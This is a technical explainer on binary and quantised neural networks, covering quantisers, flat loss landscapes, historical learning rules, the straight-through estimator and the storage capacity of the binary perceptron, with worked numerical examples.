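# Binary and quantised neural networks: why they are hard to train, and how reliable the results are

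## What a binary or quantised network is, and why its loss is flat

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned from examples. Computers usually store each weight as a 16- or 32-bit floating-point number, and engineers call either format full precision. A quantised network restricts its weights, or the intermediate results it computes with them, to a small set of values. The size of the set is usually given in bits, since b bits can distinguish 2^b values. A binary network is a quantised network with only two values, usually −1 and +1.

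Rounding weights to fewer bits can save a lot of memory. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) report that the 16-bit version of a language model with 27 billion weights takes 54.66 GB, while the one-bit version takes 3.80 GB. But rounding makes training harder, because the standard method adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, and rounding turns that slope into flat steps.

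### Units, layers and training

A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias, c), and passes the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c through a fixed activation function. The result is the unit's activation. Units that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each of the ten digits an image might show. Mitchell (1997) describes learning as choosing a value for every weight while the network's structure stays fixed.

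Choosing requires a measure of error. The loss compares the network's answer with the right one, for example by squaring the difference, and averages over the training examples. It is a function of the weights, and its gradient is the list of its partial derivatives: for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight rises and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill,

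w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Then it repeats, often millions of times.

Back-propagation is the bookkeeping that computes all these derivatives. It applies the chain rule from the output backwards. For a weight w that feeds a unit with sum z and activation a,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂w.

The middle factor is the slope of the activation function. For a weight in an early layer, each path to the output adds a product to the gradient. That product includes the slope at every unit along the path, so if any one slope is zero, the path's contribution is zero.

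All of this assumes that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, introduces smooth activation functions for this reason. With a threshold unit, a tiny weight change meant to fix one misread digit can flip the unit's output and change the answers on all the other images.

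### Rounding to a few values

The function that maps a real number to the nearest allowed value is the quantiser. In the uniform version the allowed values are evenly spaced. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, write the symmetric b-bit form as

q(x) = s · clamp(round(x/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1).

Here s is the step size, "round" takes the nearest integer, and "clamp" replaces any value outside the limits with the nearer limit. With b = 3 and s = 0.1, the allowed values run from −0.4 to 0.3. A weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3, with a rounding error of 0.04. A weight of 0.57 also becomes 0.3, with a clipping error of 0.27. A larger step reduces clipping but increases the maximum rounding error, which is s/2.

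At one bit this grid would contain only −s and 0, so binary networks use a grid without a zero. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, squeeze the weights into the range from −1 to 1 and then apply what amounts to

q(x) = 2 · round((2^b − 1)(x + 1)/2) / (2^b − 1) − 1.

Two bits give the values −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. One bit gives the sign function, which is −1 for negative x and +1 otherwise. Usually a scale factor α multiplies the sign, so the two values are −α and +α. This factor is commonly the mean absolute value of the weights it applies to.

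At low precision, designers must choose whether the grid includes zero. The 2-bit grid (−2, −1, 0, 1) can switch a weight off but has only one positive level, while the grid (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) is balanced but has no zero. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that balanced grids work better for language models at 2 bits, and grids with a zero work slightly better at 3 and 4 bits. Ternary weights, limited to −1, 0 and +1, are balanced and include zero, and they need log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. Scale factors also take up storage. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) store one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, so their "1-bit" format uses 1.25 bits per weight.

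Weights can be rounded once, when training ends, but activations change with every input, so the hardware has to round them as the network runs. In *XNOR-Net*, Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) built two types of image classifier, one with only binary weights and one in which the inputs to the convolutional layers are also binary. Few networks are binary throughout. Zhou and colleagues did not quantise the first and last layers in most of their experiments, and Maskey and colleagues quantised only the middle of their language models.

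Methods also differ in when they round. Post-training quantisation rounds a trained full-precision network, with little or no further training. Nagel and colleagues report that this is mostly enough at 8 bits, but Liu and colleagues report that below 4 bits it often reduces accuracy considerably. Quantisation-aware training puts the quantiser into the forward pass during training, so that the weights adapt to it. This generally works better at low precision, but back-propagation then has to pass through the quantiser.

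### What fewer bits save

Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4. Nagel and colleagues estimate that it also cuts the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, because the computation needed to multiply grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. When weights and activations are both binary, no multiplication is needed. The product of two numbers from {−1, +1} is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a computer can store +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, compare two strings of bits with a single logical operation (XNOR, which outputs 1 wherever the bits match), and count the ones. If m of N positions match, the weighted sum is m − (N − m) = 2m − N. For example, (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1) match in three of four positions, so the sum is 2.

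Rastegari and colleagues reported that binary networks use 32 times less memory and run convolutions 58 times faster, but the 58 comes from counting high-precision operations. Measured speedups are smaller: in *Larq Compute Engine*, Bannink, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2020) found that binary convolutions ran 8.5 to 18.5 times faster than full-precision ones on a Pixel 1 phone. Ordinary processors can multiply and add floating-point numbers in a single instruction, but they have no single instruction for the binary equivalent. Bannink and colleagues calculate that one common phone processor can do at most 78 binary multiply-and-add steps per cycle, compared with 8 in floating point and 32 at 8 bits. The advantage in raw arithmetic over a good 8-bit network is therefore about 2.4-fold.

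Low-bit weights alone may barely speed up a network. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports a ternary language model that needs 498 MB where the full-precision version needs 1,197 MB, but takes 9.41 milliseconds per token against 9.52, because it runs on standard multiplication routines. Galanti and colleagues' one-bit model is 14 times smaller than its parent model but only 1.32 times faster on a set of programming tasks, though it uses 2.38 times less energy. Low-bit weights reliably save memory, but the speed gain depends on the chip and the software written for it.

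### A step where training needs a slope

A unit with a sign activation, no bias, weights (0.4, −0.3) and input (1, 1) has a weighted sum of 0.1, so it outputs +1. Lowering the first weight by 0.05 reduces the sum to 0.05, and the output stays +1. Lowering it by 0.15 instead reduces the sum to −0.05, and the output flips to −1.

Now suppose the right answer is −1 and the loss is the squared difference between the output and that answer. The table compares the sign unit with one that uses a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose output also lies between −1 and +1.

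| First weight | Sum | Sign unit: output | Sign unit: loss | Tanh unit: output | Tanh unit: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | +1 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | +1 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | +1 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.90 |

The sign unit's loss is 4 when the first weight is 0.3 or more and 0 when it is less. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.3, where the loss jumps and has no derivative. Each gradient descent step from 0.4 subtracts η times zero, so the weight never changes, although lowering it by just over 0.1 would give the correct answer. For the tanh unit, the derivative at the start is about 2.18, so one step with η = 0.1 lowers both weights by about 0.22 and the loss from 1.21 to 0.46.

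The loss stays flat between jumps even with more training examples. Each example adds a step at a different place, and the average of finitely many step functions is another step function, with more and smaller steps. The loss is therefore piecewise constant. Its derivative is undefined at the jumps, which lie on boundaries that take up no volume, and zero everywhere else. Ying (2026) points out in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* that quantised activations are enough to cause this, even with real-valued weights.

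*A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the gradient of the task loss was identically zero when training through a quantiser. The only gradient the weights received came from an added penalty on large weights, which was unrelated to the task.

Quantised activations and quantised weights both flatten the loss, but they create different problems. With quantised activations, the problem is the lack of a useful derivative. The weights in the example could take any real value, and good values were close by, but the slope was zero and gave no direction towards them. If inputs come from a continuous range, averaging the loss over all possible inputs, and not just the training set, can smooth out the steps and produce a nonzero slope. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019)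 studies training by reference to the gradient of this average, called the population gradient, which can't be computed from a finite training set. In practice, people replace the zero derivative with a made-up one. The simplest way is the straight-through estimator, which treats the step as the identity during the backward pass.

Quantised weights are hard to train because they can take only discrete values, so a small gradient step can round back to where it started. Suppose a unit has a tanh activation, which lets the derivative through, and two weights that can each be only −1 or +1. For the input (1, 1), the weights (+1, −1) give a sum of 0 and a loss of 1, while (−1, −1) gives a loss of almost 0. At (+1, −1) the derivative with respect to each weight is 2, but a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.8, −1.2), which rounds back to (+1, −1). The standard remedy is to keep a real-valued latent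 weight for each binary weight, so that small steps can add up until the sign changes.

More data would not remove the flatness, even in principle. *LOTION* (Kwun, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as an average over the whole population of inputs, and it is still piecewise constant once the weights are quantised. Without a useful derivative, training becomes a search among combinations of weights, and N binary weights have 2^N possible settings. Bannink and colleagues cite both obstacles as reasons why binary networks are hard to train, although they describe the missing derivative by its consequence, the mismatch between the made-up gradient and the function the network computes.

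### Generalisation and disturbance

The purpose of lowering training loss is to get good answers on new inputs. The generalisation gap is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. For example, a network that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 7% of new ones has a gap of 5 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself show that a network is good, since one that guesses at random has a gap of about zero. This matters when comparing networks of different precision, because a network with fewer bits may fit its training data worse, which can shrink the gap without any improvement on new data.

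Reliability also includes how a network behaves when something, such as its input, changes slightly after training. Suppose each input to the earlier sign unit, with weights (0.4, −0.3) and input (1, 1), can move by 0.15. Of the four ways to move both inputs by that amount, only lowering the first and raising the second flips the output. The input becomes (0.85, 1.15) and the sum becomes −0.005. A random disturbance would usually miss this change, but an adversary who knows the weights would pick it immediately. If +1 was the right answer, the changed input is an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed by a small amount to make the network give a wrong answer.

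Memory faults or noise in analogue hardware can also change the weights. The smallest possible fault, one flipped bit, switches a binary weight between −1 and +1, which is the largest change it can undergo.

Rounding a network's weights to lower precision disturbs them all at once. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) describes this as a perturbation that can push a trained model away from the point to which it had converged. For example, suppose a unit has weights (0.4, −0.3), and each is replaced by its sign times their mean absolute value, giving (0.35, −0.35). For the input (1, 1.1), the weighted sum changes from 0.07 to −0.035, so a unit that outputs the sign of the sum now gives the opposite answer.

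A change in the input has no effect on a sign unit's output unless it carries the unit's sum across the threshold, and then the output jumps by 2, its full range. *Binary Neural Networks* (Qin, Gong and colleagues, 2020) mentions studies in which binary networks filter out input noise, which fits this behaviour. Flatness also complicates testing for robustness. The usual way to find an adversarial example is to follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and for a sign unit that gradient is also zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack on the unit above would fail even though (0.85, 1.15) is an adversarial example. Researchers call this gradient masking.

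## 1958 to 2013: learning rules for units that switch on or off

The earliest neural networks used units with a step activation, and their designers could train one layer of these units without derivatives. Training several layers was much harder. Back-propagation solved that problem in 1986, but only for smooth units, so researchers who wanted to keep the step activation had to find a substitute for its derivative.

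### The perceptron rule

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the perceptron, a pattern-recognition machine, in 1958. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, date the first presentation of its learning rule to 1960. For a unit whose output is −1 or +1, they write the rule as

w ← w + α · (d − y)/2 · x,

where x is the list of inputs, y is the unit's output, d is the desired output and α is a step size, which Rosenblatt normally set to 1. If the output is right, d − y is zero and the weights stay as they are. If it is wrong, the rule adds the input to the weights or subtracts it from them.

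The sign unit on which gradient descent got stuck had weights (0.4, −0.3), input (1, 1), output +1 and right answer −1. Here (d − y)/2 is −1, so the new weights are (0.4, −0.3) − (1, 1) = (−0.6, −1.3). The sum drops from 0.1 to −1.9, and the output becomes −1. A correction always moves the sum towards the right side of the threshold, by α times the squared length of the input.

Correcting the weights for one example can make the unit misclassify another. But if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule finds one after a finite number of corrections. Otherwise the rule never stops, and Widrow and Lehr warn that it often fails to find weights with a low error even when they exist.

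Some simple tasks have no such setting. Suppose a unit with two inputs should output +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. For (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) it needs w₁ + w₂ + c ≥ 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c ≥ 0, and adding these gives c ≥ 0. For the two mixed inputs it needs w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. No bias c satisfies both. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, but only a small fraction of the functions of many inputs.

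### Hidden units have no target

A second layer removes this limit. One unit can output the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 1 and another the sign of −x₁ + x₂ + 1. Each outputs −1 for a different one of the two mixed inputs and +1 for all other inputs. A third unit that outputs +1 only when both do then solves the matching task. The first two are called hidden units because their outputs go only to other units.

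The perceptron rule can't find the weights of hidden units because it needs a desired output d for every unit it trains, and the training examples supply one only for the final output. When the network's answer is wrong, either hidden unit or the output unit could have caused the error. Rosenblatt's machine had a layer of threshold units before the trained one, but its connections were random and fixed.

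Bernard Widrow and his students at Stanford partly solved the problem in the early 1960s with Madaline, a network in which a layer of trainable sign units fed a single fixed unit. The fixed unit could, for example, output the majority value of its inputs. Because the fixed unit's behaviour was known, the training procedure could work out which changes in the first layer would correct the answer. Suppose the right answer is +1 and three of five first-layer units output −1. One of the three has to change, and Madaline Rule I picks the one whose sum is closest to zero, because it needs the smallest change in its weights. Widrow and Lehr call this principle minimal disturbance, meaning that training should correct the current error while disturbing as little as possible of what the network has already learned. The group built a hardware version with 1,000 weights.

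Rule I works only because the second layer is fixed. Attempts to train several layers failed, and Widrow's laboratory turned to signal processing for about 20 years. In 1987 Widrow and Winter introduced Madaline Rule II, which finds targets for hidden units by trial and error. When the network gets an example wrong, the procedure takes the first-layer unit with the sum closest to zero, flips its output and checks the network's answer. If the number of wrong outputs falls, it adjusts the unit's weights in the direction of the flip. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. It then tries other units with small sums, optionally pairs and triples of units, and then the next layer.

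The rule keeps the hard threshold in every layer, but the search can get stuck where none of the flips it tries helps. Trying more combinations of flips soon takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 hidden units form 499,500 pairs. Some later methods for training binary networks without a derivative also search over flips.

### Back-propagation and the move to smooth units

Back-propagation replaces the trial flips with a calculation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter from 1986, gave each hidden unit j the error signal

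δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ,

where zⱼ is the unit's sum, f′ is the slope of its activation function, and k runs over the units that receive its output. Starting from the output errors, one backward pass computes the signal for every hidden unit, at about the cost of a forward pass.

Rumelhart and colleagues point out that the factor f′ rules out threshold units, because a step has no usable slope. They mostly used the logistic function instead, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1 with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

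Paul Werbos published backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, and David Parker rediscovered it in 1982, but few people noticed until Rumelhart and colleagues presented it. Widrow and Lehr think the idea never occurred to neural network researchers in the 1960s largely because those researchers worked almost entirely with hard thresholds. In a small experiment with a two-input unit, Widrow and Lehr compared how the mean squared error varies with the weights for different types of output. They concluded that the error is typically much easier to minimise with a sigmoid output than with a sign output.

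A few researchers kept working on hard thresholds for practical reasons. They are easier to build and compute, and a unit with inputs of −1 and +1 needs no multiplication because it only adds some weights and subtracts others. As early as 1987, Bernasconi's *Analysis and Comparison of Different Learning Algorithms for Pattern Association Problems* proposed a version of the new training rule for threshold units.

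### Four ways to keep the threshold

One way to get a slope is to make the weights random. Bartlett and Downs (1992), in *Using random weights to train multilayer networks of hard-limiting units*, observed that if the weights have a smooth probability distribution, the probability that a threshold unit switches on is differentiable, even though each output is still a step. For example, if the weights of the earlier sign unit have independent normal distributions with means 0.4 and −0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, the unit outputs +1 for the input (1, 1) with probability 0.556. Lowering the first mean by 0.05 reduces this probability to 0.528, whereas the same change made no difference when the weights were fixed.

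Training can therefore follow the gradient of an average. Estimating that gradient takes extra computation, and Bartlett and Downs give upper bounds on how much. In their two examples, the method performed about as well as back-propagation with sigmoid units. Methods from the late 2010s that learn a probability for each binary weight use the same kind of averaging.

Goodman and Zeng (1994), in *A learning algorithm for multi-layer perceptrons with hard-limiting threshold units*, kept the hard threshold in the forward pass but replaced its slope with that of a sigmoid in the backward pass. They called the result a pseudo-gradient. For the stuck sign unit, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the output is 4. With tanh as the sigmoid, the slope at a sum of 0.1 is 0.99, so the pseudo-gradient for each weight is 3.96. One step with η = 0.1 changes the weights from (0.4, −0.3) to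 about (0.00, −0.70), and the output becomes −1.

In *Discrete Recurrent Neural Networks for Grammatical Inference*, a related paper on networks that process strings of symbols, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth explain why this might work. They imagine standing on one side of a step and wanting to go down. The sigmoid's slope shows which way is down, and a steeper slope means the step is nearer. They call this a "heuristic hint". For networks with one hidden layer, Goodman and Zeng go further and argue that the pseudo-gradient always points downhill.

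The string experiments also provided an early comparison of rounding during training with rounding afterwards. Zeng and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in at each new symbol, to decide whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a grammar. When they rounded a trained network's fed-back activations to two values, its accuracy on its training strings fell from 100%. Networks trained with the rounding learned the grammars.

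Rounding also made the networks more stable. In earlier experiments by the same group, 14 of 15 networks with real-valued activations became unstable on long strings, because small deviations accumulated until the network could no longer distinguish its internal states. With only two values per unit, each state is a fixed point and can't drift. The benefit depends on the task, though, and rounding suits grammars of this kind because they have a finite number of discrete states.

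Researchers now call any such substitute slope a surrogate derivative. Goodman and Zeng's pseudo-gradient is the closest forerunner of the straight-through estimator, which uses a constant slope of 1 instead of the slope of a sigmoid.

Corwin, Logar and Oldham (1994), in *An iterative method for training multilayer networks with threshold functions*, gradually turned a smooth network into a threshold network. They first trained it with ordinary logistic units, then continued training with steeper and steeper curves σ(gz), where g is the gain. As g goes to infinity, the curve becomes a step. They showed that if a trained network has a small error, a small increase in the gain changes that error only slightly, so further training can undo any increase in error at each stage.

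The gain has to rise gradually because a steep curve is flat almost everywhere. At z = 0.1, the slope of σ(gz) is 0.25 for g = 1 and 1.97 for g = 10, but only 0.0045 for g = 100. In theory the procedure could need many stages, but a modest number was enough in Corwin and colleagues' simulations. Later methods that sharpen a soft quantiser during training use the same approach. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons*, Bengio (2013) considered a similar approach, in which growing noise gradually forces units towards 0 or 1. He rejected it because he wanted units that output exact zeros so that training could skip computation, and gradual hardening produces those zeros only at the end.

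*A learning rule for very simple universal approximators* (Auer, Burgsteiner and Maass, 2008), whose first results date from 2002, describes the parallel delta rule, which uses no slope. The rule trains a network laid out like Madaline, with one trainable layer and a majority decision. If the network's output is too high, every unit with a sum of zero or more subtracts the input, scaled by a learning rate, from its weights. If the output is too low, every unit with a negative sum adds the scaled input to its weights. Madaline Rule I has to compare the units' sums to decide which units to change, whereas the parallel delta rule sends all units the same signal ("up", "down" or "neutral"), which takes less than 2 bits.

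The rule also pushes a unit's sum away from zero if it has the right sign but lies within a margin γ of zero. Because the rule keeps each unit's weight vector at length 1, moving the input by a distance r changes the sum by at most r. A unit whose sum is at least γ from zero therefore can't flip unless the input moves by at least γ. This is a small guarantee against disturbed inputs, and Auer and colleagues cite theoretical work in which larger margins also give better error bounds for new data.

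On eight standard classification datasets, networks of three such units trained with the parallel delta rule scored between 71.7% and 97.3%. Back-propagation with three hidden units did better on seven of the eight, by 0.5 to 7.6 percentage points, so Auer and colleagues are generous in calling their results comparable with other methods. The rule did better than Madaline on four datasets and worse on four. More recent attempts to train binary networks with simple local error signals have a similar aim, but they have to train several layers, while the parallel delta rule trains only one.

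### Random binary units and the unbiased estimator

The version of the idea that caught on came from Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 online course. In the lecture *Using noise as a regularizer*, Hinton proposed making logistic hidden units binary and random in the forward pass, and running the backward pass as if they were ordinary logistic units. In lecture 15b, he suggested treating the hard threshold as the identity function in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credited him with this second idea, named it the straight-through estimator and compared it with three alternatives.

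They were looking for a way to train the gating units used in conditional computation, not trying to build binary networks. In conditional computation, a network uses only some of its parts for each input, and gating units decide which parts to run. A gate saves computation only if it outputs exactly 0 most of the time.

Two of the four methods avoid a purely binary unit. One of them, the noisy rectifier, adds random noise n to the sum a and outputs max(0, a + n). The output is often exactly zero, and when it is positive the slope is 1, so back-propagation works as usual. The noise occasionally gives a gradient even to a unit that is normally off, although Bengio and colleagues worried that some units would stay off for a very long time.

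Their "stochastic times smooth" unit computes p = σ(a) and outputs √p with probability √p, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is √p · √p = p. For p = 0.25, it outputs 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half. The gradient passes through the smooth factor √p.

The third method uses a binary unit and estimates the gradient without bias, meaning that the estimates are right on average. The unit outputs h = 1 with probability p = σ(a), and h = 0 otherwise. Write L₁ for the loss when h = 1 and L₀ for the loss when h = 0. The expected loss is

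E[L] = p L₁ + (1 − p) L₀.

Since the slope of p with respect to a is p(1 − p), the gradient of the expected loss is

∂E[L]/∂a = p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀).

Computing this directly would mean running the network with the unit on and then with it off, for every unit. The estimator needs only one run, and multiplies the observed loss L by the difference between the output and its probability:

ĝ = (h − p) · L.

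With probability p this equals (1 − p)L₁, and with probability 1 − p it equals −p L₀. The average is p(1 − p)L₁ − (1 − p)p L₀, which equals the gradient above.

The estimator is a special case of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 for learning from rewards. REINFORCE multiplies the reward or loss that follows a random choice by the derivative of the log-probability of that choice. This derivative is 1 − p when h = 1 and −p when h = 0, so it equals h − p in both cases. The method only has to send the value of the loss to every unit, so it needs no back-propagation through them.

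The estimator's weakness is its high variance. Suppose p = 0.5, L₁ = 10 and L₀ = 11. The true gradient is −0.25, but a single estimate is either 5 or −5.5. Reducing the standard error to the size of the true gradient would take about 440 independent samples.

Subtracting a constant b from the loss helps. Since h − p averages zero, (h − p)(L − b) has the same average for any b. Bengio and colleagues show that the variance is lowest for

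b = E[(h − p)² L] / E[(h − p)²],

which is a weighted average of the losses. In the example b is 10.5, and both possible estimates become exactly −0.25. With a single random unit, this choice always removes the variance completely. In a network with thousands of random units, however, the loss also changes because of what all the others happen to do, and no constant can remove that noise.

### The straight-through estimator

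In the fourth method, the estimated gradient with respect to the sum is simply the gradient with respect to the output:

g = ∂L/∂h.

Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying this by the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to what Goodman and Zeng had done and to Hinton's first proposal. They got better results without the slope.

For a single sign unit, the straight-through estimator gives Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. With the squared error (y − d)², the estimated gradient for the weights is 2(y − d)x, so a gradient step is w ← w + 2η(d − y)x, which is the perceptron rule with α = 4η. For the stuck unit and η = 0.1, the step lowers both weights by 0.4, to (0, −0.7), and corrects the output. Later work on generalisation extends this link between the estimator and the perceptron rule to larger networks.

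The straight-through estimator is biased. Bengio and colleagues observed that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is no longer guaranteed when the gradient passes through more hidden layers. Even for one random unit, the sign can be wrong unless the loss only rises, or only falls, as h goes from 0 to 1. Squared error meets this condition when the right output is 0 or 1. But if the loss is (h − 0.3)² and the unit switches on with probability 0.1, the true gradient is 0.1 · 0.9 · (0.49 − 0.09) = 0.036, while the straight-through estimate averages 0.1 · 1.4 + 0.9 · (−0.6) = −0.4.

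With two layers, the straight-through estimator can give the wrong sign because it ignores how far each second-layer unit is from its threshold. Suppose a first-layer unit with output h feeds two second-layer units, A and B, which output 1 when their input sums are positive and 0 otherwise. The sums are h − 0.5 for A and 2h + 10 for B, and the network outputs A minus B. Changing h from 0 to 1 switches A on and leaves B on, so the network's output rises by 1. The estimator treats both units as if they passed the change straight through, and gives 1 − 2 = −1. Using the slope of a sigmoid instead would almost eliminate B's contribution, because that slope is less than 0.0001 at a sum of 10. Proofs about when the straight-through estimator can be trusted began to appear only in 2018.

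Bengio and colleagues tested all four methods on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A gating network with 400 hidden units controlled 2,000 gates, each of which switched one linear unit on or off. They trained each gate to be nonzero about 10% of the time, so only about 200 of the 2,000 linear units had to run for each image. For testing, they replaced the random choices with fixed thresholds. The last three rows of the table show comparison networks without binary gates. The two sigmoid versions had only 200 gates, all of them active, to keep computation similar.

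| Gating unit | Training loss | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.0033 | 1.42% | 1.39% |
| Noisy rectifier | 0.00067 | 1.52% | 1.87% |
| Binary, unbiased estimator | 0.0099 | 1.78% | 1.89% |
| Stochastic times smooth | 0.0044 | 1.86% | 1.96% |
| Rectifier without noise | 0.000063 | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Sigmoid with noise | 0.0018 | 1.88% | 1.87% |
| Sigmoid | 0.0032 | 1.97% | 1.92% |

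The straight-through estimator, though biased, had the lowest validation and test errors, which surprised Bengio and colleagues because it was also very simple. The unbiased estimator, which is right on average but noisier, had the highest training loss. It worked only with a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gating network than for the rest, as one would expect from noisy gradients.

The straight-through network also misclassified fewer test images than the rectifier without noise (1.39% against 1.60%), although its training loss was about 50 times higher. This could mean that hard random gates help a network generalise, but the evidence is weak. The difference is 21 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and Bengio and colleagues did not report how much the results varied between repeated runs. Their network also had only one layer of gates, so the experiment did not test the estimator through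 several layers, where they had warned that its estimates could have the wrong sign.

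## 1988 to 2026: why good binary weights are hard to find even for one unit

The straight-through estimator supplies a derivative, but good binary weights are still hard to find, even for a single unit. Physicists and mathematicians have studied the single-unit problem, called the binary perceptron, since the late 1980s.

The unit has n weights, each −1 or +1, and outputs the sign of its weighted sum. It must classify αn patterns, each a list of n random inputs with a random label of −1 or +1. The ratio of patterns to weights, α, is called the constraint density. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, simplify the task by multiplying each pattern by its label, so that the correct output is always +1. A solution is then a set of weights that makes the weighted sum positive for every pattern.

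### The worst case

The task is easy with real-valued weights. If two lists of weights classify every pattern correctly, so does any average of the two, which means the solutions form one convex region. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a point in such a region efficiently. This argument fails for binary weights because the average of (+1, −1) and (−1, −1) is (0, −1), and 0 is not an allowed weight.

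Deciding whether a binary solution exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but an efficient method that worked for every set of patterns could be used to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. P would then equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false, though nobody has proved it. According to *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, the problem is NP-complete at any positive density of patterns per weight, so a low density does not remove the worst case.

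NP-completeness implies only that, if P and NP differ, every efficient algorithm fails on some sets of patterns, which could be rare and contrived. Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, notes that we can seldom infer much about typical inputs from a worst-case result like this. Researchers therefore study random patterns and ask what happens with probability close to 1 when n is large.

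### Solutions exist up to 0.833 patterns per weight

A counting argument gives a first limit on what a unit with n binary weights can store, which for large n is one random pattern per weight. The weights have 2^n settings, so they can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(αn) possible labellings of αn patterns. With 100 weights and 110 patterns, at most one labelling in 1,024 has a solution.

The true limit is lower. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to predict that solutions exist only up to α ≈ 0.833. For real-valued weights the limit is 2, which Thomas Cover had derived in 1965. At a density of 1.5, for example, a unit with real-valued weights can typically fit all its patterns, but rounding those weights to signs cannot preserve the fit because no binary solution exists.

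The counting argument misses the true value because it uses the average number of solutions, which can be far from the typical number. The average is 2^((1−α)n), or 2^100 at α = 0.9 and n = 1,000, yet a typical set of patterns at that density has no solution. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, explains that rare sets of patterns with enormous numbers of solutions dominate the average. The patterns in these sets happen to lean in a common direction, so weights that suit one pattern tend to suit the others.

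Proving the prediction took more than three decades. In the late 1990s Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, showed only that the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, then obtained 0.833 as a lower bound. They started from the inequality

P(X > 0) ≥ (E[X])² / E[X²],

where X is a number of solutions. If X is the number of all solutions, the rare sets of patterns make the right-hand side almost zero. Ding and Sun instead used an iterative algorithm to estimate the average of all solutions, held that estimate fixed, and counted only solutions that stood in a prescribed relation to it.

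Their theorem guaranteed solutions only with positive probability, not with probability close to 1, and it assumed that an explicit function of one variable is negative except at two points. Later work by Xu and by Nakajima and Sun raised the probability to close to 1 by showing that the change from solvable to unsolvable is sharp. Huang proved the matching upper bound, assuming that an explicit function of two variables is never positive. Ordinary numerical calculations supported both assumptions but didn't prove them, since rounding errors could hide a violation. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for every quantity. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

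### Most solutions are isolated

Below this density there are exponentially many solutions, but finding one may still be hard because almost all of them are far from any other. Distance here usually means the Hamming distance, the number of weights in which two settings differ. Huang and Kabashima used the replica method to predict that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to n, and that this distance grows with the density. Researchers call this property strong freezing.

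In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (2026) proved that for every positive density α there is a fraction δ such that, with probability approaching 1, almost all solutions have no other solution within distance δn. The share of exceptions is at most e^(−c√n) for some positive constant c.

Flipping one weight almost always breaks a solution, because every solution classifies some patterns only barely. With 10,001 weights, inputs of −1 and +1, and 5,000 patterns, each weighted sum is an odd number with a standard deviation of about 100. If the sums at a solution follow the positive half of a bell curve, about 1.6% of them, or 80, equal exactly +1. Flipping one weight moves every sum by 2, up or down with nearly equal probability. The flip therefore misclassifies each of the 80 patterns about half the time, and all 80 stay correct with probability about 2^(−80). Across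 all 10,001 possible flips, the expected number that give another solution is around 10^(−20).

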